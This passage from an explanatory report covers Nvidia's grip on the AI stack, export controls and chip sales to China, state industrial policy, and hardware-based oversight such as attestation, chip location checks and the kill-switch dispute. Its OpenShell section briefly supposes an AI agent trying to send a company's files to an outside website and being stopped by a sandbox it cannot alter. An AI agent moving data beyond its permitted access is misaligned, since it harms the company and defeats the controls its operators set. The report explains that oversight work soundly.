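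Arm and Hugging Face both supply companies that compete with their would-be owner, so both purchases raise the worry that a neutral supplier would stop being neutral. But Nvidia's rivals would have needed years to replace Arm's designs, while anyone can copy a model from Hugging Face to another site if its license allows it. No court ruled on the Arm purchase, so it is better evidence of how regulators think about such deals than of what they can prove.

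American judges have been more willing than regulators to accept promises. The Justice Department lost its attempt to stop AT&T from buying Time Warner in 2018, partly because Time Warner's television networks had offered distributors arbitration over prices. In 2023 a judge refused to halt Microsoft's purchase of the game maker Activision after Microsoft signed long contracts to keep a popular game on rival systems. Nvidia's neutrality pledge would be more persuasive in court if the company signed similar contracts with AMD and Google, with fixed terms and an arbitrator.

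### Possible remedies

A ban on tying is fairly easy to evade, because a company can sell each product alone and still discount the pair too steeply for rivals to match. China's conditions therefore also forbid worse prices for customers who buy the products separately. An authority that copied these conditions would have to decide which discounts reflect real savings, and it would achieve little inside Nvidia's NVL72 rack unless it made Nvidia redesign it.

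To improve interoperability, an authority could start by ordering Nvidia to drop the CUDA license's ban on translation layers. It could check compliance just by reading the next license, but the gain would be modest because translated kernels often need retuning. Ordering Nvidia to open NVLink to any accelerator maker on published terms would help rivals more, but engineers would have to judge whether Nvidia was withholding technical details. Such orders can be hard to enforce. The European Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to share information that rivals' servers needed, and was still fining it in 2008 for charging too much for that information.

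Non-discrimination requirements suit the allocation of scarce chips and the running of Hugging Face. Seven of the ten conditional merger approvals that China published between 2020 and April 2022 included fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, according to Clifford Chance (2022), which notes that such terms often need long and expensive supervision. For Hugging Face, a monitor could rerun a sample of requests under the old rule for choosing a default provider. If the old rule would have sent 40% of them to companies with Nvidia GPUs and the new one sent 60%, Nvidia would have to explain the difference. The quality of its support for rivals' chips would be harder to check.

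Blocking the Hugging Face purchase would need no supervision afterward. It is also the only remedy the department could lose by waiting, since Nvidia expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. But blocking it would rule out any improvements Nvidia's money could bring to the site. The department has fewer options with the Groq deal, because it cannot order engineers who have changed employers to go back. It might help to make Nvidia release them from any agreement that stops them from joining or founding a competitor.

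## How do governments use AI stacks in industrial policy?

The US Commerce Department is helping American companies sell whole AI stacks abroad, while the Justice Department examines whether Nvidia's deals shut out rivals. China is funding its own stack and rejecting many of Nvidia's chips. Gulf and European governments mostly buy American hardware but try to keep control of some other layers of the stack.

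### The American export program

President Donald Trump created the American AI Exports Program in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320 to spread American technology and make other countries less dependent on AI from US adversaries, above all China. Officials now call it the American SI Exports Program, because a later order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government documents.

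Companies apply in groups, or consortia. Each has to offer five layers, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026):

1. Hardware and related infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services
2. Systems for collecting, preparing and labeling data
3. AI models
4. Security measures for the models
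5. Applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or government administration

Compilers and numerical libraries are not a separate layer, although they do the most to make software dependent on one maker's chips. Buyers get them with the hardware. A consortium must be able to supply all five layers, but a customer may take only some of them, so the package bundles the layers without tying the purchase of one to another.

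An American company has to lead each consortium. Foreign companies may join unless they come from, or are controlled by someone from, a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. Commerce presumes that the hardware is American enough if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, though a package that falls short may still qualify. The threshold is difficult to meet with accelerators because TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Suppose a package contains $100 million of hardware, of which $45 million is American content. Adding $12.3 million of entirely American equipment would raise the share to 51%, so consortia have a reason to enlarge the bundle.

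The company that owns the model must normally be at least 51% American. A French model, such as one of Mistral's, could still qualify if it is open-weight and an American company deploys, secures and supports it. In exceptional cases, Commerce may also accept a foreign supplier of models or hardware as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in packages for its home country. Commerce excludes all Chinese open-weight models, even though foreign buyers can download them for free.

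In return, American diplomats present the approved packages to foreign governments and companies. Consortia may also get faster reviews of export licenses and referrals to federal lenders, but the Commerce Department does not promise them a license, a loan or a customer.

The program started slowly, with delays and confusion even before applications opened in April, according to Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026). The International Trade Administration had 78 applications by the end of June, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). That was three times as many as officials had expected, and they worried about having too few staff, the news agency IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The agency had meant to decide on each application within about 80 days, or by mid-September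 at the latest.

The Commerce Department approved the first 33 export packages on November 16, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). One comes from Salesforce, which sells business software and makes no accelerators. It combines Salesforce's cloud service, data-management tools, a platform for running AI agents, and models from Salesforce and other developers. A company may join several consortia, so Nvidia could supply the hardware for many competing packages. The program may therefore do more to spread Nvidia's chips than to spread any one company's models.

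The Commerce Department is offering these packages for sale, and Stan mentions no buyer yet. Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal that doesn't include all five layers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If a consortium sells $10 billion of equipment abroad but would have sold $8 billion without help, the program has added only $2 billion. As long as Nvidia cannot fill all its orders, even that $2 billion probably means fewer deliveries to other customers.

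The call for proposals partly addresses this objection. Commerce favors markets where a buyer is choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern, and where US involvement could change the choice. But it can approve a package for any country and has no fixed scoring system, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how much this preference affects its decisions.

### The case for and against selling chips to China

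Huang has long argued that the United States should let Nvidia sell in China. Developers there who write for CUDA add to its libraries and publish models that run best on Nvidia's chips. If they cannot buy those chips, Huawei gets a large home market without its strongest competitor. It can use the revenue to improve its kernels and later sell its stack abroad.

Opponents reply that computing power limits what Chinese developers and the Chinese military can do with AI, and that China cannot yet make enough good accelerators, so every chip Nvidia sells there eases the shortage. They also argue that the software tie won't last, because the Chinese government is determined to replace American technology and will use Nvidia's chips only until it can.

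The United States began restricting sales of advanced accelerators to China in October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the US government later restricted those too. But in December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, the strongest chip of the Hopper generation, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Nvidia had shipped only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips to mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nearly all the Nvidia accelerators that IDC counted in China in the first half of the year must therefore have been other models, or have arrived without Kessler's office knowing.

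By then, Beijing was mainly responsible for holding up the sales. An Associated Press story, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), reports that China had turned to promoting domestic chips by the time Trump agreed to the H200 sales. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China approved imports case by case, and that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

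Many of the chips went to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 H200s would draw roughly 150 megawatts. In early November 2026, the Russian CNews report *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* reported that hundreds of thousands of chips were idle in Hong Kong.

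On November 17 Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia would stop selling H200s to China, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026). Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

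According to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026), Huang returned as chief executive 11 days after resigning, and members of Congress want to question him about export controls. It is unclear whether he will keep to Kress's decision.

### Testing the two arguments

Nvidia's sales forecast for the current quarter assumes no data center computing revenue from China. It still expects total revenue of about $130 billion, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, which reprints the company's announcement. That is 12% more than in the previous quarter, but the current quarter has an extra week, so revenue per week would rise only about 4%. Losing China costs Nvidia little at the moment because it can sell the chips elsewhere.

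The zero could result from Nvidia's decision or from Beijing's import limits, so it does not settle the argument over software. The earlier history is more informative. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The fall to 34% by the first half of 2026 supports his claim that the controls gave Chinese chip makers an opening. But when the United States allowed sales again, the Chinese government kept most of the chips out. Sales can keep developers on CUDA only if their government lets them buy the chips. Beijing may eventually have restricted Nvidia even without the American controls, but there is no comparison case to show what would have happened.

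There is good evidence that the chips would have added a lot of computing power. Allowances of 100,000 chips each for two companies total 200,000, which is 35% of the number of accelerators Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. DeepSeek's reported return to Nvidia's chips for training also suggests they would have been useful. However, the controls have not stopped Chinese developers from releasing leading open-weight models.

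The opponents' case is therefore more convincing today, mainly because China has already chosen to build its own stack. Huang's argument was probably stronger several years ago, when Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips freely and had little reason to work on Huawei's software.

### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia's chips in other countries, which keeps their developers working with CUDA. The US Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict these rentals in November. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export advanced chips to a foreign data center that the exporter knows will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license, until about mid-February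 2027. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, although Commerce issued it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). If the rule works, fewer Chinese developers will write for CUDA, the outcome Huang warned about. The administration has evidently decided that denying them computing power matters more than keeping them on CUDA.

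The same rule affects countries that the export program is trying to win over. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report certain information. An American hyperscaler can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, which makes it harder for these countries to own their AI stacks than to rent them.

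### China's support for its own stack

China began subsidizing its chip industry long before the American export controls. Its main state chip fund dates from 2014, and a third round in May 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. The money goes to the whole industry, including factories and the companies that make their equipment.

Other measures increase demand for Chinese accelerators. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects that were less than 30% complete. The Financial Times reported the same month that some provinces were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centers with domestic chips. The discount offsets the chips' lower energy efficiency. For example, if a data center with Nvidia chips pays 40 million yuan a year for electricity, one with Chinese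 chips that use 40% more electricity for the same work would pay 56 million yuan at the normal price but 28 million with a 50% discount.

China has many chip makers, each with its own compiler and kernels, and subsidies for chips don't solve the resulting software problem. If a new model needs 300 kernels and eleven companies each write their own, they have to write 3,300 in total. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, leads an open-source project called FlagOS to reduce this duplication. The project's engineers write kernels in Triton that can run on several makers' chips. Huawei has opened CANN, but that helps only with Huawei's chips.

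Limiting imports of Nvidia chips gives domestic chip makers more sales over which to spread the cost of software. Small buyers would struggle to fund a new competitor together, but a government can make them do so by requiring them to buy the competitor's product. In the meantime, developers such as DeepSeek have to work with fewer or less reliable chips.

### Gulf states as customers

Oil-rich Gulf states have the money and electricity for large data centers but need American permission to fill them with Nvidia's chips. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028. QAI, the country's national AI company, may receive up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The agreement limits physical and remote access to the chips and requires operators to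 check who their customers are.

Two thirds of this computing power would therefore be in Qatar but run by American operators, who would decide which software to install and which customers to accept, within the terms of the deal. The United Arab Emirates has a similar arrangement. G42, an Abu Dhabi company with close ties to the state, is building a 1-gigawatt data center that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate.

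Saudi Arabia has spread its orders among suppliers. Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, announced deals in 2025 with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Groq, and it develops its own Arabic language models. If Nvidia raises its prices, Humain can buy more from AMD. But all four suppliers are American, so one change in US export policy could affect them all.

### European plans to depend less on others

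European governments have focused mainly on public computing capacity. By October 2025 the EU's supercomputing partnership had chosen 19 "AI factories", where researchers and startups can use public machines, many of them with Nvidia GPUs. The European Commission also wants up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and in 2025 it announced plans to raise €20 billion for them. If Nvidia received half of that at a 75% gross margin, its gross profit would be €7.5 billion. This public capacity would reduce European developers' reliance on American clouds but not on American chips.

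Europe has had little success in replacing foreign chips with its own. The EU aims to make 20% of the world's chips by 2030, but the European Court of Auditors noted in 2025 that the Commission's forecast was 11.7%. The DARE project started that year to develop European processors, including one for AI. Its €240 million budget for the first three years is about what Nvidia spends on operating expenses in three days.

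Europe is stronger at the model layer, where Mistral develops open-weight models that customers can run on their own machines. Mistral also announced a cloud service in 2025, but it planned to run the service on 18,000 Nvidia GPUs.

### Who controls each layer in Switzerland

Switzerland shows how much control a small, rich country can get over its AI stack. Its national supercomputer, Alps, began full operation in 2024. The American company HPE built it with 10,752 Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an Nvidia CPU and GPU. In September 2025, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus, a language model with up to 70 billion parameters that they had trained on Alps.

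| Layer | What Switzerland controls | What suppliers control |
|---|---|---|
| Building and access | The site, the power supply and who may use the machine | Little |
| Accelerators | Owns the chips and can run them for as long as they work | Nvidia and HPE supply replacement parts and new generations, under US export rules |
| Network | Owns and configures the equipment | HPE supplies parts and updates for its own switches |
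| Driver, compiler and libraries | Can keep running the installed versions | Nvidia writes fixes and security updates and decides how long to support the chip |
| Frameworks and training software | Can copy and change the open-source code | Outside developers decide what goes into the main versions |
| Model | The parameters, training code and data preparation for Apertus | Nothing essential |
| Support | Its own engineers run the machine and find many faults | HPE and Nvidia repair faults in hardware and closed software |

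No supplier can withdraw Apertus, because its open license lets anyone use it and it runs on machines other than Alps. Training the largest version took about 6 million GPU-hours, equal to running the whole Alps computer for 23 days. But Alps has only about 0.5% of the computing capacity of the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in a single quarter of 2026, and Apertus was well behind the strongest models of its time.

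If supplies stopped, Alps would decline slowly. If 5% of its chips failed permanently each year, it would still have about 9,200 after three years. An unrepaired security flaw in Nvidia's driver could cause trouble much sooner, because Swiss engineers cannot read or change all of the code. Replacing Alps when it becomes outdated would be harder, since Switzerland has no domestic maker of comparable chips.

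In January 2025 the Biden administration threatened that replacement with the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted 18 close allies from limits on advanced chips but not Switzerland. The rule would have let Switzerland import about 50,000 GPUs over two years without special approval. That would have been enough for four more machines the size of Alps, but not for one of the 100,000-chip data centers that the EU is planning. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 regulation formally ended it.

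## Does control of the stack make AI easier or harder to oversee?

Governments that want to regulate AI need facts that are hard to get from outside a data center, such as where the accelerators are and what software they run. Nvidia makes the chips, their drivers and much of the software for managing them, so it could collect some of this information or enforce certain rules itself. For now, most of the tools it offers for doing so are meant for the chips' owners, who can usually choose not to use them.

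### What a supplier can observe or enforce

When a GPU starts up, it first loads its firmware, the low-level software that runs the device. Nvidia signs each firmware file with a secret cryptographic key, and the chip won't run a file that fails the signature check. This protects owners against tampered firmware, but it also means only Nvidia can change what the firmware does.

Attestation lets a chip prove to someone elsewhere which software it started with. Nvidia's data center GPUs have supported it since the Hopper generation:

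1. The person checking sends the GPU a random number, so that the answer has to be new.
2. The GPU returns the number with digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings. It signs this report with a key that Nvidia put in the chip at the factory.
3. The checker confirms the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones Nvidia publishes for each version.

A successful attestation check shows that a GPU is genuine and runs a known version of Nvidia's firmware, but not which model it is running or for what purpose. Customers use attestation mainly with confidential computing, which encrypts their data so that the cloud company renting out the machine cannot read it. This can make oversight harder, because the cloud company has less to report if a regulator asks what a customer was doing.

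Management software also records each GPU's temperature, power use, errors and workload, which would give a supplier clues about what its customers do. If 20,000 GPUs ran near full power for 60 days and exchanged data in regular bursts, their owner would probably be training a large model, though the supplier could not tell whether it was a chatbot or a weather model. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor GPUs across many data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review investigation.

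| Capability | Status in December 2026 | Who decides whether to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware | In Nvidia's data center GPUs | Nvidia |
| Attestation | In Nvidia's data center GPUs since Hopper | The operator |
| Usage data | In Nvidia's management tools | The operator |
| Location reports | Possible with Fleet Intelligence | The operator |
| Rules for AI agents | In OpenShell, a free Nvidia program | The operator |
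| Required location checks on exported chips | In a bill before Congress | The US government would |
| Automatic reports of large training runs | Only proposed | – |
| Remote shutdown by the maker | Nvidia says its GPUs do not have it | – |

Google has more control over its chips because it runs most of them itself. Two people told Reuters that its parent company, Alphabet, tracks the location of Google's TPUs to protect them from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

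### OpenShell and rules for agents

A supplier can also restrict what AI software does. AI agents need access to files, passwords and the internet to be useful, but they can do damage with all three. Nvidia's open-source program OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. The operator writes a policy file that lists what the agent may use, and Nvidia says OpenShell denies everything else by default.

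Suppose a company has an agent fix a fault in its billing program. The company's OpenShell policy lets the agent change files in one folder and connect to one test server. If the agent tries to send the folder to an outside website, OpenShell blocks the connection because the policy doesn't allow that site. Nvidia designed OpenShell to apply the rules at the system level, so the agent cannot change them to allow the site. The rules only limit the agent's access, so engineers still have to check whether the repair is any good.

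OpenShell doesn't depend on controlling the accelerator, and companies that make no chips, such as Docker, offer similar sandboxes. Nvidia does connect OpenShell to its own hardware in a reference design that adds another Nvidia product, Sentry, and enforces some rules on the company's BlueField-4 network processors. A customer that adopts the whole design has one more reason to buy Nvidia's network equipment.

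Neither Nvidia nor any government sets the policy in OpenShell, so the software helps a company supervise its own agents but gives outsiders little beyond code they can inspect. A regulator could change that by requiring companies to keep their policies and show them to inspectors.

### The case for overseeing AI through chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues made an early and detailed case for governing AI through computing hardware in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Accelerators are physical objects, so they are easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. Governments can detect large data centers, deny chips to particular buyers and count how many each buyer has. Few firms can design or manufacture advanced chips, so governments can do this through a handful of companies. The paper describes how governments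 could use this control to see who is able to develop powerful AI, steer computing power toward or away from particular users, and enforce rules on how they use it. It also warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power, and advises governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

Faster chips weaken the argument that large training runs are easy to detect. At 40% of peak speed, about 32,000 H100s would need 90 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations using 16-bit numbers. About 900 Rubin GPUs, filling 13 racks, could do it in the same time using four-bit numbers. The largest runs are now far bigger and still need enormous sites, but a regulator who wants to find every run above a fixed size has to look for smaller and smaller installations.

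### Location checks

The proposal closest to becoming law covers only the location of chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has very few staff to track chips through long chains of resellers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. In May 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

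One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its own key. Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways. A reply that takes 6 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore therefore comes from at most 900 kilometers away, a range that includes the data centers of southern Malaysia. The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The test works better for ruling places out than for finding a chip, because a reply that takes 30 milliseconds might come from China, or from Malaysia over a slow connection. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s.

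Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports.

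The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The options include timed replies, on-site audits and certification by an American company that keeps the chips under its control. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that Commerce could choose just one of them. The act could therefore take effect without adding location tracking to any chip. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are longer than those in the 2025 bill.

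Chip makers are more likely to be able to comply than their public statements suggest. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had said in private discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster said the company never put anything in writing, so the account is one-sided. Still, independent experts had told Reuters in 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*).

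On December 8, 2026, congressional negotiators released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026). One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of December 9, Congress had not passed the defense bill, but Bloomberg expected it to do so within days. Negotiators may have changed the committee's wording on location checks.

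Supporters argue that the checks would allow more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that without them, officials have to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which make smuggling easier. A Malaysian company that could prove where its chips were might get a license that officials would otherwise refuse. The checks would not show what the company did with the chips. The committee's version also would not cover accelerators that stay in the United States, where the leading American developers have many of their largest data centers.

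### The "kill switch" dispute

Nvidia objects most strongly to controls that could disable a chip remotely. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". He noted that hospitals and air-traffic systems use them, and argued that hostile governments and criminals could exploit any built-in control. His main historical example was the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s and would have held the keys to. A researcher found a flaw in it, and few people bought it. Reber did not object to optional software that the owner controls, which would include Fleet Intelligence.

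The fear of a kill switch had some basis. When Foster first described the legislation to Reuters in 2025, the plan was to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The second measure has since been dropped. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies to Nvidia that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only prevents the act from being read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation. A chip maker could still add a kill switch voluntarily. *Chip Wall* (Shao, 2026), a law-journal article, criticizes the act on cybersecurity grounds even without a kill switch.

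In mid-2025, soon after the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. It also demanded documents, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. The agency cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking but published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed.

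Nvidia cannot easily prove its denial, because outsiders cannot read most of its firmware and only Nvidia can sign a new version. A Chinese bank that trusts today's firmware still has to trust every later update or stop installing updates. Location checks would add to this distrust even if they could not switch anything off. They would give Huawei another argument for its own chips, although China was already limiting Nvidia imports for other reasons. American customers have the same reason to be wary of closed firmware on Chinese chips.

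### A supplier's conflict of interest

Nvidia would have a conflict of interest as an overseer, because it profits when its customers use more computing. If its usage data suggested that an AI developer buying $10 billion of equipment a year had broken a safety rule, reporting the developer could cost Nvidia $7.5 billion a year in gross profit, and perhaps some of the value of its shares in the developer. The conflict is weaker during a shortage, when other buyers are waiting for the equipment.

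Nvidia also develops models, so if Mistral had to send it detailed usage data, a competitor would learn how many GPUs Mistral was using and when it was training something large. A government could reduce this problem by having Mistral send the data directly to an official agency, with Nvidia supplying only the tools.

The recent smuggling hearings tested how far a supplier's own account can be trusted. Senators asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that lawmakers suspect of passing chips to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether Huang had really "counted every one" of those chips, as he had told Bloomberg. Huang testified that he had not known of any diversion through Megaspeed. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman,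 2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Even if all of this is accurate, Nvidia's sales records did not show him where the chips ended up. That is a good argument for automatic checks, and for having someone other than the seller review the results.

### One stack or several

Outside evaluators also depend on suppliers. The White House has given leading AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who repeats a developer's test on the same chips and libraries may repeat its errors. If a test had triggered the cuBLAS error that lasted through several versions of CUDA, the developer and the auditor would have got the same wrong numbers, and their agreement would have proved little. Repeating the work on another maker's chips can expose such faults, as it did for the faulty TPU training that Sun and colleagues studied. But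 most library errors affect only certain matrix sizes and formats, so few are likely to change a safety test's conclusions.

A widely shared stack can also spread a fault to many organizations at once. In July 2024 a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A bad Nvidia driver would probably spread more slowly, because data center operators usually test new versions before installing them. But a security flaw that had been in the driver for years would already be in most of the world's AI data centers.

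Having several stacks avoids these problems but makes supervision more work, because each stack has its own firmware, compiler and way of reporting what it is running. If inspection tools cost a government agency $20 million per stack, tools for Nvidia's would cover about 60% of the computing capacity that Epoch AI counted. Tools for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei would cover the rest for another $80 million. The $100 million total is small beside the $55 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data center, but engineers who understand all five kinds of firmware would be harder to find than the money.

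Common standards could remove much of the extra work of inspecting several companies' chips. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that checks firmware and signs attestation reports. If all chip makers used it or something similar, inspectors could verify their chips in much the same way, even if each company kept its own software libraries. This looks better for oversight than a single dominant stack, because inspectors could use a common method without every chip being exposed to one company's faults. They still couldn't verify Huawei's chips unless China agreed to take part, however much of the stack American companies controlled.

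### What a model-sharing site can screen or remove

A site that hosts a published model has some control over it. Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and leaked passwords, and it lets developers require approval before users download a model. It can also remove a model or block downloads. In 2022 it blocked downloads of a language model trained on posts from the message board 4chan, after researchers objected. Either step stops new downloads from the site but does not affect copies people already have.

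Testing models for dangerous abilities would be a much larger task than scanning files. At $3 per GPU-hour, spending one GPU-hour on each of Hugging Face's 3 million models would cost about $9 million. A serious test of a large model needs many GPUs for much longer, but most of the models are small or are variants of others. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it could afford to screen far more models than an independent Hugging Face could.

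Deciding what to remove is the harder problem. Nvidia would be judging models that compete with Nemotron, and Huang's neutrality pledge sets no rules for removals. Nvidia also depends on the US government for export licenses, so it might give in to pressure to drop Chinese models more readily than an independent site would. Published criteria and an outside appeals body would make its decisions easier to check.

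### Whether American bills reach chip makers

Separately from the export controls, Congress is considering three bills on the most advanced AI models. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have models evaluated and could block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

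These bills regulate companies as developers of AI, so Nvidia might come under them for its models, but not for supplying chips. An earlier federal draft covered only "frontier developers" with more than $50 million in revenue, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Nvidia easily meets the revenue condition, but its models may be too small. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, took about 7 × 10²⁴. Nvidia would have to train a model with about 15 times as much computing to cross a threshold set at California's level.

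The SAFE AI Act comes closest to using hardware for oversight. It would let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a developer's models improve or the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is the easiest of those inputs to measure. Officials could enforce a limit on computing power using the developer's own records, and could check them against records from its chip supplier or cloud company. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.
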